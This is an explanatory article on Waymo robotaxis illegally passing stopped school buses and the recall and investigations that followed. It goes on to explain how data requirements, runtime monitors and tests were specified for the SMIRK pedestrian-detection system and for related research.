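In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and no account of these incidents mentions anything unusual about the buses. When a US school bus stops for children, its driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the left side of the bus. Other drivers have to stop until the lights go off and the arm goes back in. Waymo corrected its software in November 2025 and recalled the old version in December, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

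### Atlanta, 22 September 2025

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation on 17 October, describes a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approaching the right side of a school bus from a side street while students were getting off. The car stopped, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, left across its front, and left again down the road along its whole left side. It drove near the students, passing first the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them, and then the stop arm.

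Waymo said the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. This is a plausible explanation for why the car set off, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. It doesn't explain why the car kept going after it rounded the front of the bus. The crossing arm and the students were on the car's side of the bus from the start.

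An engineer could have covered this case without foreseeing the driveway by writing a requirement such as "A stopped school bus with its crossing arm out, or with children near its door, shall count as loading even if the car cannot see its lights". The training data would then need recordings of loading buses seen from the right and from the front, including some with the lights hidden.

NHTSA had only one media report of an incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

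### Austin's bus cameras

Most of the evidence came from the Austin Independent School District in Texas. Since 2024, all 519 of its buses have carried cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By October 2025, the cameras had recorded Waymo cars doing this 12 times. On 29 October, the district asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

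Austin ISD had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars, about one and a half a week since the school year began, when its lawyers wrote to the company again on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that in one case a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted another six cases since May, the latest on 11 November.

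Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Drivers stop at a stop sign and then go, so his description fits the fault Waymo later reported.

### A recognised bus and an overridden rule

Waymo described the fault on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions.

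After that change, a car could correctly slow down or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. While the car was yielding, the software could use the new predictions to determine that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for clearing the way then made the car drive on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

According to this account, the software had recognised the bus and the car was already yielding to it, so more pictures of school buses, in any colour, would not have helped. The software wrongly ranked making way for a priority vehicle above staying stopped for a loading school bus. Waymo's remedy corrects that order, so it should work even when the prediction is wrong.

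Data may still have contributed to the wrong prediction. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the new method was learned. If it was, the training recordings probably contained many city buses waiting to pull out and far fewer school buses that would stay stopped. A predictor trained on them could easily mistake a stationary school bus for one waiting for a gap in traffic. Recordings of school-bus stops that continued until the stop arm retracted might have corrected this.

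The missing rule was easy to write in advance because traffic law already contains it. As a requirement, it could read: "While a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, the car shall not move off to make way for another vehicle." A requirement for test data could also have caught the fault, since Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release. That requirement might read: "Before each release, the software shall process 5,000 recorded school-bus stops, each running until the stop arm has retracted, and shall not move off early in any of them."

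Waymo presumably had recordings of many school bus encounters. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as putting the number of encounters at "thousands" a week. With a few violations a week, cars running the faulty release may have moved off early in about one in 1,000 encounters, though this is a rough guess. At that rate, a test with 500 recordings would have a 61 per cent chance of missing the fault, and a test with 5,000 would have a less than 1 per cent chance.

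### The fix and the recall

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing why the cars had begun to pass school buses more often. On 30 October the company decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. It installed the correction across the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that the updates were in place, and the district replied in a letter of 20 November that five more violations had followed. These violations are weak evidence that the correction failed, because installation had just begun on 5 November and a car that passed a stopped bus a few days later may still have had the old software. *Feds ask Waymo* dates all five after 17 November, which would make them much stronger evidence, but School Transportation News reports that the district counted from Waymo's letter of 5 November.

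The regulator pressed Waymo for a recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the district's letter. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It called its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

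The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, about eight hours each school day. This would have narrowed the operational design domain, as Waymo did in 2026 for roads likely to flood. Waymo would have lost a good deal of business, but the restriction required no new data and did not depend on finding the right cause.

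The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the correction, so it did not change how the cars drove. Waymo's report to NHTSA links the fault to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. It dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but describes a car slowing to 5 mph in an event that Waymo found through its own monitoring. The Atlanta car stopped, and the regulator learned of that incident from the media. These may be two accounts of one event or two separate events.

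The fault can't account for every violation. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the August release. Austin's starts in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September. The recall report gives no other explanation for the earliest cases.

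### Seven school buses in a car park

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo some of his buses and a car park for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and he said his staff did whatever Waymo asked. Waymo was apparently referring to this session when it told reporters of a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

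Signal lights can differ between makes in shape, brightness, position and rhythm, and Waymo could record those differences directly during the session. The staff could also set the lights and the stop arm on request, so Waymo could be more certain of the right label for each recording than with recordings from the street.

Four hours is enough to record a fair number of combinations of signal, angle and distance. If Waymo wanted each of the seven buses with its signals off, with amber warning lights on, and with red lights on and the arm out, from eight angles and at three distances, there would be 504 combinations. Two cars recording for four hours would have just under a minute for each.

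But every recording would show the same car park in the weather of a single session, and seven buses are just over 1 per cent of the district's fleet. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that their network had learned the plain grey background of its extra pictures, and software could learn the car park in the same way. The session presumably also lacked heavy traffic, children stepping off the bus, and a driveway that hid the lights. The recordings could help software read a bus's signals, but they could do little to correct the fault in the recall report, which arose when the software judged that the car was in another vehicle's way.

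Peña later told a US Senate hearing that Waymo was working with the district to collect data on lighting patterns and had already made some software fixes. According to The Verge, he did not commit to keeping its cars away from school buses in the meantime. Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that engineers can hardly know what to design around without some understanding of everything that might happen. That is a good reason to collect data, but a weaker one for school bus signals, which engineers can look up before a car encounters a bus.

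### The remote assistant's "No"

The best-documented violation came on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the correction had reached every car. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 am to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

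An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's driverless cars from a distance. Another vehicle went by, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no collision. Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route.

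The fault on 12 January was different from the one in the recall report. The car stopped, and its software had not determined whether there was a school bus with active signals ahead. The car stayed stopped until a person answered that question, but the answer was wrong.

More data like the recordings from the car park might have prevented this if the software sent the agent a query because it could not read the lights on that make of bus. Better recognition would have made no difference if Waymo's design requires a person to confirm every stopped school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not cover what the agent could see.

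Sending doubtful cases to a person, as suggested for the green school bus, helps only if the person answers them more reliably than the software. Waymo could check this by testing its agents as it tests its software, using recorded school-bus stops and a maximum allowed share of wrong answers. It could also limit the damage from a wrong answer with a rule such as "The car shall not pass a possible school bus based on one remote answer while its cameras detect flashing red lights".

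On 3 December, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its software or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may drive on despite a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies these buses, and whether its approach varies by location.

### Whether the car-park data failed

FOX 7 Austin lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December, after the car-park session. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes video of the 19 December violation, in which an adult and a child cross in front of a Waymo car that slows down without fully stopping. These three violations and the two January incidents brought the district's count to 24. Hafezizadeh called the continued violations after the session "the unfortunate part".

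Recordings can't change a car's behaviour until engineers have labelled them, trained and tested new software on them, and installed it, so these violations don't show that the new data was ineffective. The first came within days of the session. Waymo told The Independent that it was still "reviewing these learnings", and it has not announced when, or whether, the recordings went into a release. In the 12 January violation, a person also gave a wrong answer, which the data could have prevented only by making the question unnecessary.

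The violation counts in Austin are too small to show whether the November update brought the "material improvement" Waymo claimed. The district counted 19 violations in the roughly 13 weeks before 20 November and five in the eight weeks after. If school holidays took up three of those eight weeks, the earlier rate would have produced about seven or eight violations in the remaining five. At that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four.

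### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo answered most of the criticism by comparing its cars with human drivers. Peña told KSAT in December that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". He also said Waymo's cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

The figure for pedestrian injuries covers driving in general, and a car can illegally pass many loading school buses before a child happens to be in its path. The claim about school buses is the relevant one, but Waymo gave no numbers with it. According to the recall report, before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the report does not give those rates either.

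Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the camera programme. At that rate there would be about 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's 24 illegal passes would be roughly 0.7 per cent of them. Waymo's cars therefore broke the law less often per encounter than other vehicles only if they made more than about 0.7 per cent of all encounters with stopped school buses in Austin. Nobody has published that share. In its letter of 3 December, the regulator asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but calculating the share would also require the number of encounters for all vehicles.

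The events of 12 January are inconclusive. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and only the Waymo car is known to have stopped before passing. Someone watching only that street might well have judged the Waymo car the most careful vehicle there.

Human drivers seem to learn from a fine. According to FOX 7 Austin, about 98 per cent of the drivers the district cites do not get a second citation. Waymo's cars share their software, so the fleet resembles a single driver with 24 violations, although that driver covers far more miles than any person. Unlike a fine for a human driver, a correction that works would reach every car at once.

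### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the fault. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces the investigation that began with Atlanta. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as stating that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025.

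That statement is about a different set of incidents from the district's count or the citations in the recall report.

| What the count includes | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars passing Austin's school buses | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Waymo cars passing Atlanta's school buses | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 |
| Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
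| Incidents in NHTSA's investigation | Not public | Not public; most came after 17 November 2025 |

Blad gives 23 for Austin instead of 24. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the regulator's total is hidden and that opening a query is not a finding against Waymo.

A lower limit for the regulator's figure can still be estimated. At least 14 of the Austin cases and six of the Atlanta cases happened before 17 November 2025. If NHTSA counted all 20, the majority that came after that date must be at least 21 cases. The Austin and Atlanta counts up to January include at most 13 of these, so at least eight must have happened after those counts ended or in other places.

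According to the statement, most of the incidents happened after the remedy, so the correction did not end the problem. This does not mean that the cars got worse. The faulty release had been in broad use for only about nine weeks before 17 November, and the period afterwards was much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the weekly rate had dropped.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is the strongest evidence on Waymo's side, although a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first event in the recall report, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The 12 citations in the recall report came in seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November would have brought more than 30. Luck could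 not explain a fall to zero, provided that the districts kept issuing citations and Waymo's cars kept driving at school hours.

The correction Waymo still needs depends on what caused the later incidents. If the cars were still moving off to make way for other vehicles, the change of priorities did not work. If most of the incidents resembled the one on 12 January, the change may have worked, and Waymo would need to improve how its software reads a bus's signals or how its staff answer questions about them. Waymo's separate recall over police hand signals, which Rivers reported on 30 November, also concerned cars that failed to stay stopped. The software may therefore have a more general problem of driving on too soon after a correct stop. A test set could reveal this only if its recordings continue until the car is allowed to move.

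## Pedestrian detection: a data specification written out

Waymo's recall reports do not include the company's data requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever asked for recordings of school-bus stops that run until the stop arm retracts. SMIRK is a far smaller system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator, but it is completely open. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, code, images and test results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The team came from a Swedish research institute and several engineering companies. The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, which may be one reason documents like this are rarely public.

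### From a hazard to a set of images

SMIRK has a radar, a camera and a learned pedestrian detector. When the radar picks up an object that the car is on course to hit within four seconds, the detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and the result passes a second check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) has since presented the method in a journal. Engineers using AMLAS first decide what the learned component is responsible for and write its requirements. They then prepare the data, train the component, test it and install it in the system. The process yields 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, which the engineers use to build a safety case, a written argument that the component is safe enough for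 its stated use.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads between green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result could be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, the result could also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it. The first hazard leads to a data requirement in four steps:

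| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement for the learned component | Identify the pedestrian when the collision is less than four seconds away |
| Performance requirement | Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres |
| Data requirement | Include images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain |

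A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in several of the other performance requirements. A published table links four of the six performance requirements, including this limit on misses, to the data requirements that support them. If the system missed a pedestrian, an investigator could follow these links to the images, or start from a missing kind of image and identify the hazard it affects.

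The first draft did not require the detector to work regardless of the pedestrian's size or appearance. Reviewers added both requirements during a formal inspection, after reading the document separately and comparing their findings. This supports the National Academies' advice to have people write or check requirements independently.

### Where the 7 per cent comes from

The chain explains why there is a limit on misses, but not why the limit is 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues took the matching target of 93 per cent accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it worked for SMIRK.

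Because the camera supplies ten images a second, a detector that misses the pedestrian in 7 per cent of images does not necessarily miss 7 per cent of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, fewer than two in a million runs of five images would be missed entirely. But a person who looks unusual in one image also looks unusual in the next, so misses tend to cluster. Another requirement is therefore that, in 99 per cent of runs of five images, the detector misses the pedestrian at most once.

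Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for these components from those of the whole system. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, for a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane. They started from a limit of one failure in 100 million hours and calculated that the car's estimate of its position in the lane may be wrong by more than 66 centimetres for at most 143 consecutive camera frames. Assuming that each failure makes the next one more likely, they calculated that the lane detector must be right in 97.3 per cent of frames.

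They then set the requirement at 88.9 per cent, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline tests. They give no calculation for this last step, so the number depends partly on judgement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also warn that a probability target does not protect against gaps in the data. A detector can fail every time it receives a kind of input missing from its training set, as Brown's classifier might with the green bus. They argue that engineers must eliminate such failures during development.

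### Twenty data requirements

SMIRK's data requirements come under the four headings that Ashmore and colleagues proposed. There are 20 in all, including these:

| Heading | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 7 | "All data samples containing pedestrians shall include one single pedestrian" |
| Complete | 7 | Images at "all distances to crossing pedestrians from 10 m up to 100 m" |
| Balanced | 3 | "The data set shall contain both positive and negative examples" |
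| Accurate | 3 | "All bounding boxes produced shall include the entirety of the pedestrian" |

A program can check most of these requirements. Accuracy was especially easy to check, because the simulator places each pedestrian and supplies the outline. A team that labelled photographs by hand would have had to measure its own labelling errors.

The requirements for balance are the vaguest. One calls for a mix that "ensures AI fairness with respect to gender", without giving a proportion. The team made half the figures men, 37.5 per cent women and 12.5 per cent children. This roughly follows pedestrian deaths in Sweden, where the shares are 57, 31 and 12 per cent, but with the share of women raised for fairness. Another team could have used the shares for all pedestrian accidents, in which 27 per cent of the victims are under 20, and claimed to meet the same requirement.

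A single picture of an empty road would satisfy the requirement for negative examples (images without a pedestrian). Photographs of real roads happen to contain dogs, signposts and bins, but a simulated road contains only what a script puts there. SMIRK's negative training images show either an empty road or a cylinder. How to specify negative examples for synthetic data is an open question, according to Borg and colleagues.

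Even a precise requirement helps only if somebody checks it directly. One of the 20 requirements was that the data include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripts that generated the images use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still. The team cited the varied shapes of the outlines, which suggest arms and legs in different positions, as evidence that the data met the requirement. Counting the speeds would have revealed the omission. It was probably harmless, since SMIRK later braked for all three stationary pedestrians in its driving tests.

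### Eight figures from a catalogue

The simulator comes with a catalogue of human figures, and the team used eight of them. Each figure crosses or walks along the road in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Five geometric solids cross the road in 20 scenarios each, to test whether SMIRK brakes for things that are not people. The result is 185 gigabytes of data with nearly half a million images, divided as follows:

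| Set | Human figures | Solids | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development (training and tuning) | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual clothes | Cylinder | About 139,000 |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone | 139,526 |
| Final test | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 |

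The requirement to include every type of pedestrian applies to the data as a whole. SMIRK's data meet it, yet the detector's training images showed only three adults, and no children or construction workers. The team used different figures for training and testing because there were only eight figures and the scenery hardly varied, so a detector tested on the figures it had trained on could have scored well by memorising them. But a customer who read only the requirement would probably assume that the training images included children. A data requirement should specify whether it applies to the training set, the test set or both.

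### Test results

On the final test, the detector alone found 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians within 80 metres, although it had not seen any of the three human figures before. Training on examples of some people was therefore enough for it to recognise others, at least against one kind of simulated background.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
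| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

These are percentages of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96 per cent in the first row.

The test divides the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box by the total area the two cover. A detection counts as false if the result is below 0.5, even if the box contains most of a person. About half of the detector's false detections were pyramids. The rest were children with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would be right.

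The last row reveals a discrepancy between two published limits. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of the runs, but the results use a limit of 3 per cent. With its monitor, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues report that it meets all the requirements.

The team also drove the simulated car through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 20 and 15 metres away. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with solids. The pedestrian scenarios were supposed to include every pair of listed conditions, but 25 are too few, because six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. For example, the boy never comes straight towards the car.

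### The monitor and the construction worker

A runtime monitor flags inputs during operation that are unlike the training examples. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The first compresses a picture to about 3 per cent of its size, and the second tries to rebuild the picture from the compressed version. The compressed version is too small to hold every detail, so the networks learn to rely on what their training pictures have in common. As a result, they rebuild similar pictures well but unfamiliar ones badly.

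The monitor checks whether a picture is unfamiliar by averaging the squared differences between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt version. If the average is above 0.004, SMIRK does not brake.

The team first gave the monitor the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or thick fog, but the road and fields filled so much of the image that replacing a person with a cone barely changed the average. The monitor now receives only the part around the detected object, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. The team also switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

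In the final test, the monitor rejected every solid and cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

Nearly all of the 2,762 extra misses seem to involve the construction worker. The "male" group had 2,546 of them, and he was the only man in the final test. All of them happened within 50 metres. He should account for about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images at that range, or 29,000, so the monitor rejected him in nearly 9 per cent of them, which is above the 7 per cent limit. SMIRK's overall figure of 3.2 per cent is within the limit because the monitor rarely rejected the woman or the boy. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the boy, whom they considered the hardest case, and SMIRK met them easily.

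Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently, whatever the later images contain. In the driving tests, SMIRK still braked immediately for the construction worker in all four of his scenarios, so the rejections may depend on positions that those tests left out.

The monitor worked as designed, since the construction worker looked unlike the three people in its training pictures. Pictures of thirty differently dressed people might have helped, but more pictures of the same three would not have.

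The monitor examines only objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, so it can prevent braking but never cause it. If someone is wearing a strange costume, the monitor may overrule a correct detection, but it cannot help if the detector misses them. The team accepted this because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot undo a sudden stop. That reasoning fails in a car without a driver, and a warning or gentle braking might be a better response to something unfamiliar.

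A confident mistake can also pass the monitor, because the quality of a rebuilt picture does not depend on whether the detector's answer is right. A scarecrow in a jacket and trousers has much the same shapes and colours as a man, so the autoencoder would probably rebuild it well, and the car would brake. Similarly, Brown's training pictures contain green vehicles and vehicles with rows of windows, so an autoencoder trained on them might rebuild a green bus well. The monitor would then accept the classifier's answer of "military".

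### A public data set that failed its specification

SMIRK's team adapted most of its requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which studied a car approaching a British pedestrian crossing. The car had to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss them in no more than one frame in five.

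Several of their data requirements contain the word "sufficient", as in a sufficient range of pedestrians, distances or weather. Borg and colleagues removed the word to make the requirements more specific.

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote their requirements first and then compared them with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD met the requirements for image format and camera position but failed many of the others. It had no fog and no Pelican crossings, a British type of crossing with signals. Nobody in it carried an umbrella, wore a waterproof jacket or ran, and it lacked people with disabilities and people of different skin colours. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, and no images showed the effects of a worn or damaged camera.

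The detector trained on JAAD had a miss rate of 29 per cent for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, by a standard measure that averages over different false-alarm rates. The miss rate was 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall, who are generally farther away. The shortage of distant pedestrians may have contributed to the higher rate, although small figures are harder to detect anyway.

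JAAD could fail to meet the specification because the specification was based on real conditions rather than on the dataset. For example, it rains in Britain even if none of the videos show rain. SMIRK's list of pedestrian types and its images both came from the simulator's catalogue, so the data could hardly lack a listed type. This is reasonable for a system that never leaves the simulator, since it will only encounter pedestrians from that catalogue. A carmaker adapting the specification for a real country road would need a new list based on observations of traffic and accidents.

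### Pedestrians who could still be missing

A simple way to test a data specification is to look for a case, like the green school bus, that belongs in the operational design domain but can be missing from the data without violating any requirement.

Suppose the carmaker reuses SMIRK's specification. A hunter in a green jacket and trousers walks across the road between the green fields on a sunny day. He is alone, upright and moving at a steady pace, so he is within the domain. An inspector who checked the data would find men in casual clothes and mark his type as covered. None of the 20 requirements covers the colour of clothing or whether it must differ from the background.

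The catalogue also has no girls or female road workers, and the list of types doesn't mention hikers with large rucksacks or people on crutches. The specification does explicitly exclude people in wheelchairs, because it states that SMIRK is not designed for pedestrians who are sitting or lying on the road. That exclusion would be unacceptable in a real car, but because it is written down, a reviewer can object to it.

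The crossing study does better on this test because it considers which types of people may use British crossings. This revealed that its data included no people with umbrellas or disabilities. The method still depends on what the assessors think of, and they might not think of a man carrying a mattress.

A requirement can cover the hunter without naming him, for example: "The training set shall show at least 500 different people. Each of ten listed clothing colours, including the main colour of the background, shall appear on at least 30 of them." This would not cover the rucksack or the mattress, which would need a similar requirement listing things that people carry.

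### What engineers report

Interviews suggest that companies have trouble with the same step. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work with learned components for critical uses, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Their paper, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, groups the difficulties into 17 challenges.

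Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for variety or a criterion for when data are complete. One recalled being told to "collect data under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another pointed out that requiring images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road. SMIRK has a similar requirement, but a separate description specifies the kind of road. Four said they lacked guidelines for choosing data, and Heyn and colleagues found that teams often follow unwritten habits.

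The interviewees had similar doubts about monitors. One said that fewer correct detections get through when each has to pass a second check, as happened in SMIRK. The same interviewee added that a car has little computing power to spare for a monitor. Another objected that companies were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

Ten interviews can reveal problems but not how common they are. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, and asked how requirements on a function relate to requirements on data and labels. The companies were three carmakers, a supplier and a firm that labels images (*Automotive Perception Software Development*, 2023). A data requirement may have to pass through all three kinds of company, so people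 who have never met must be able to interpret it the same way. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) is based on 14 interviews at six companies about requirements for labels.

### Specifying results instead of data

Because variety is hard to define, a customer could leave the training data to the developer and instead specify how the component must perform when an image changes. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and Chechik have proposed requirements of this kind that use human vision as the standard. If people can still recognise a pedestrian after an image becomes darker or blurrier, the detector should too.

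To apply this, a team could show volunteers increasingly dark versions of the same pictures and record the darkness at which the volunteers start making mistakes. A program would then darken the test pictures up to that level and count how many of the detector's answers change. The requirement might read: "Darkening a picture within the range that people tolerate shall cause the detector to lose no more than one pedestrian in 1,000."

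A customer can run this test without access to the training data or the inside of the model, both of which suppliers may keep secret, as one of Heyn's interviewees complained. The developer can meet the requirement by collecting pictures, altering existing ones or changing the network. The earlier requirement that recolouring a civilian vehicle must almost never change the answer to "military" has the same form. Testing it would expose the fault with the green bus even if the developer had no pictures of one.

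But the method covers only changes that a program can make to an existing picture, such as darkening it. If the original test pictures show only SMIRK's eight figures, the detector could pass every version of the test and still miss a woman on crutches. Someone therefore has to specify the original test pictures and faces the same difficulty in making them varied enough, although the test set is much smaller than the training set. The comparison also needs a separate check of accuracy, because a detector that misses a person in both the original and the darkened picture gives the same result for both and passes.

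*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes extracting a generally accepted benchmark for concepts that are hard to specify, such as "pedestrian", and comparing a data set with it to find gaps. Such a benchmark could help a team remember to include people in wheelchairs or with umbrellas, but it would also lack anything missing from its source material.

### Finding gaps and filling them

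Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, combine requirements on data with requirements on performance. Their group, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, divides the operational design domain into conditions such as time of day, weather and distance. For each combination of conditions, the component has to satisfy

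P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Here *o* is the combination, *s* is the component's performance on it, *τ* is the target and *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With a target of 93 per cent and an *α* of 5 per cent, the team must be at least 95 per cent sure that the component reaches 93 per cent on that combination.

Suppose the test set has only 30 pictures of pedestrians 40 metres away in rain at dusk, and the detector finds 28 of them, or 93.3 per cent. Thirty pictures are far too few to be sure of that rate. Moustafa and colleagues call this a data gap, and the remedy is to test the detector on more pictures. If it then finds 2,550 of 3,000, or 85 per cent, the team has confirmed a performance gap and has to improve the detector.

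In both cases they would use computer-generated pictures, first to test the weak combinations and then to add training examples for them. After retraining, the team tests the component again and revises the requirements if necessary. The method starts with a limited set of combinations and adds more complex ones only where they are needed for safety.

They also argue that even small errors in a rare group can significantly raise the overall risk. But their formula for this risk weights each group by how often it occurs, so a rare group barely affects the total, as with the oddly coloured school buses. That is a good reason to apply the 95 per cent condition to each group separately, as they propose.

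The paper proposes a concept but reports no experiment, so how well the loop works in practice is unknown. Generated pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the detector, which is why Moustafa and colleagues would mix the two in training. The loop can fill only the gaps that its conditions describe and its generator can draw. With SMIRK's catalogue, for example, it could produce pictures of boys in jeans at every distance and angle, but no pictures of girls.

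## Rare driving events: how much data it takes to include them

Unlike SMIRK's simulator, which came with a fixed catalogue of human figures, real roads have no fixed list of what can appear on them. A team that records ordinary driving captures each kind of scene about as often as it occurs, so whether a rare kind appears in the data at all depends partly on luck.

### From one rare kind to ten thousand

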